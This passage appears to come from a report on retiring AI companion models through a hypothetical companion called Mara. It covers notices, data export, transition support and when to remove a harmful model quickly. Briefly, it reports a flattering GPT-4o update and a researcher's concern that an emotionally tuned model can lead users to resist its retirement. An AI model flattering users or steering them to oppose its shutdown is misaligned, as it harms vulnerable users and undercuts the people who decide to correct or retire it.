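> "Our supplier is switching off the AI model that Mara runs on. We'll move her to a new one in March. She'll keep her name and her memories, but she may sound different. You can go back to the old model in Settings until 23 April. After that, nobody can bring it back. You can also download your chats, or cancel and get a refund for the time you haven't used."

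The notice doesn't call the new model an upgrade or promise that Mara will be the same. It also states clearly who made the decision and that it is final. This matters because the forum users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* who blamed the platform often believed that their real companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and kept trying to rescue it. The study calls this an ambiguous loss, a term from grief psychology for a loss that a person can neither confirm nor rule out.

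*"Death" of a Chatbot* also suggests that companions could acknowledge a coming change in conversation. Mara should do so only when a user brings it up, and she must not beg or mourn for herself. If he asks whether she is leaving, she could reply:

> "I'm moving to a new model in March. I'll still know your films and your sister's name. You can judge whether I still sound like me."

**The export** should contain the chats and saved memories in a format people can read without the app. Having the file can also prolong the pain of the loss. One person in *"Death" of a Chatbot* kept loading archived conversations into new chatbots, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". The provider should still give people their own history, but shouldn't advertise the file as a way to bring Mara back.

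**The overlap** lets people try the new version and see what has changed while the old one is still available. They also lose the old Mara on a date they know in advance, rather than in the middle of a conversation.

**Saying goodbye** should be optional. Before 23 April the app could offer each user three choices: carry on with Mara on the new model, keep the history but start again with a character under another name, or end the relationship. The second choice is for people who would feel that the new version was an impostor. One of the GPT-4o users in Lai's study compared using a new model to "meeting a new person", and some people may find that easier if the character has a different name. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that companions themselves should suggest ending the relationship once a user has made progress with other people. Nobody has tested this, and a user could easily take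 it as rejection.

**Watching for distress** is easier during a staged release, because the provider can compare users who have moved with those who haven't. But small providers won't learn much from this comparison. If 0.5% of users trigger a crisis message in a normal week, detecting a rise to 0.6% would take about 86,000 users in each group, by the same formula used to compare two versions of Mara. A smaller provider has to rely on support staff who read complaints and know how to respond to worrying ones. Those staff should stay in place for at least a month, since the negative mood in Replika's forums lasted nearly that long.

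Support staff need to offer users more than advice to see a therapist. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many had turned to chatbots because other help was unaffordable or unavailable. One couldn't pay $200 for therapy and found even a reduced rate too expensive. A list of free services, checked before the announcement, would be more useful to such a person.

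### Which risks remain for Mara's users

Without a plan, the provider would switch Mara to the untuned model on 30 April and tell nobody. Suppose the plan's better instructions and sample replies have raised the new model's voice score from 74 to 86, close to the old model's 90.

| Risk factor | Without the plan | With the plan | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High, because her voice changes noticeably | Lower, but not gone | Some users will still feel that she isn't Mara, and after 23 April they can't go back |
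| Lack of transition support | High | Low | Users can keep their chats but not talk to the old version |
| Poor communication | High | Low | Some people won't read the notice |
| Vulnerable users | Low, since Mara is for adults in general | Low | Some of those adults are isolated, bereaved or ill, and the provider doesn't know which |

If Do and colleagues' estimates were causal and applied to Mara, adding transition support would cut the odds of lonely posts just after the change by about a third (1 − 1/1.492). That gain would be worth the work of adding an export button and running both versions for a few weeks. But only relational discontinuity was linked to larger jumps in suicidal expression, and notices and exports don't reduce that discontinuity. Matching Mara's voice may therefore protect her users more than everything else in the plan. If the provider can't get the new version close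 enough, it would do better to give Mara a clear ending than to replace her with a character users don't recognize.

### When a harmful model has to go quickly

The plan takes four months, but a dangerous model may need to be removed within days. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days of releasing it, which was a fairly easy decision because users had had little time to grow attached to it. The decision is harder when thousands of people have relied on a model for a year and evidence emerges that it encourages delusions or self-harm in some of them. Leaving it in place puts those users at risk, while removing it suddenly may harm others. Nobody has measured both harms for the same model.

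The provider can sometimes stop the dangerous behaviour first and retire the model later. For example, it could immediately send conversations about suicide to a safer model and give everyone else normal notice. Replika could have tried something similar. The Italian order concerned Italian users' data and children's access to sexual content, so the company could have acted in Italy and blocked sexual content for minors while giving adults elsewhere a few weeks' warning. However, its age checks were weak, so it couldn't be sure who was an adult.

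This won't work if the fault runs through the whole character, as flattery often does. If clinicians conclude that the model is putting people's lives at risk, the provider should remove it at once instead of giving ten weeks' notice, even if other users are attached to it. It can still do most of the rest of the plan on the same day or soon afterwards, including explaining the reason, opening the export, paying refunds and bringing in more support staff. In the forum data, practical help was associated with a smaller immediate rise in loneliness, and good communication beforehand wasn't, so the provider should offer that help even when it has to act quickly.

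The company should also be honest that safety was the reason. Some users will be angry to hear that a companion they loved was hurting people. But if the company talks about an exciting new model instead, they may reasonably conclude that it took their companion away to save money.

### Keeping, retiring or opening old models

Many users would prefer the provider to keep the old model available. Adults have paid for it, some have built their work around it, and in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option to go back reduced mourning. Lai recommends optional access to older models, archives, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Ending access to a model that still works is the provider's choice, even if it may sound like a technical necessity.

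Keeping a model running costs money, however, and the cost per person rises as users leave. An old model also lacks the safety improvements of newer ones, and people keep becoming attached to it while it is available. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who sees users' resistance as a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This concern has some basis, since people can want a companion more while enjoying it less. But a company could use the argument to dismiss any complaint, and the argument would seem stronger the more upset users were. Examining users' reasons is fairer. If they object that the replacement is worse at something, the company can test that claim.

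OpenAI gave users continued access to GPT-4o for six months after its return, but announced its final day only 15 days in advance. Wu found that posts under #keep4o peaked around the model's retirement in February, so the extra time hadn't led the campaigners to accept losing it. A better arrangement would set an end date from the start, admit only existing users, and apply current safety filters to the old model. Replika limited its restored version to people who had joined before the change, which kept new users from becoming attached to it.

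The company can still preserve the model after the end date. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed. Keeping the weights lets researchers study what users valued and makes it possible to bring a model back later, but the commitment doesn't guarantee that users will be able to talk to it again.

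Publishing the weights would give them that, if they or someone else could afford to run the model. It would suit a company that is closing and has no other way to keep its promises, much as OpenMoxie gave families a chance to keep their robots working. The case is weaker for a model that the company withdrew because it harmed people, since anyone could run it without filters and the company could never recall it. Mara's provider can't publish the weights because it only rents her model.
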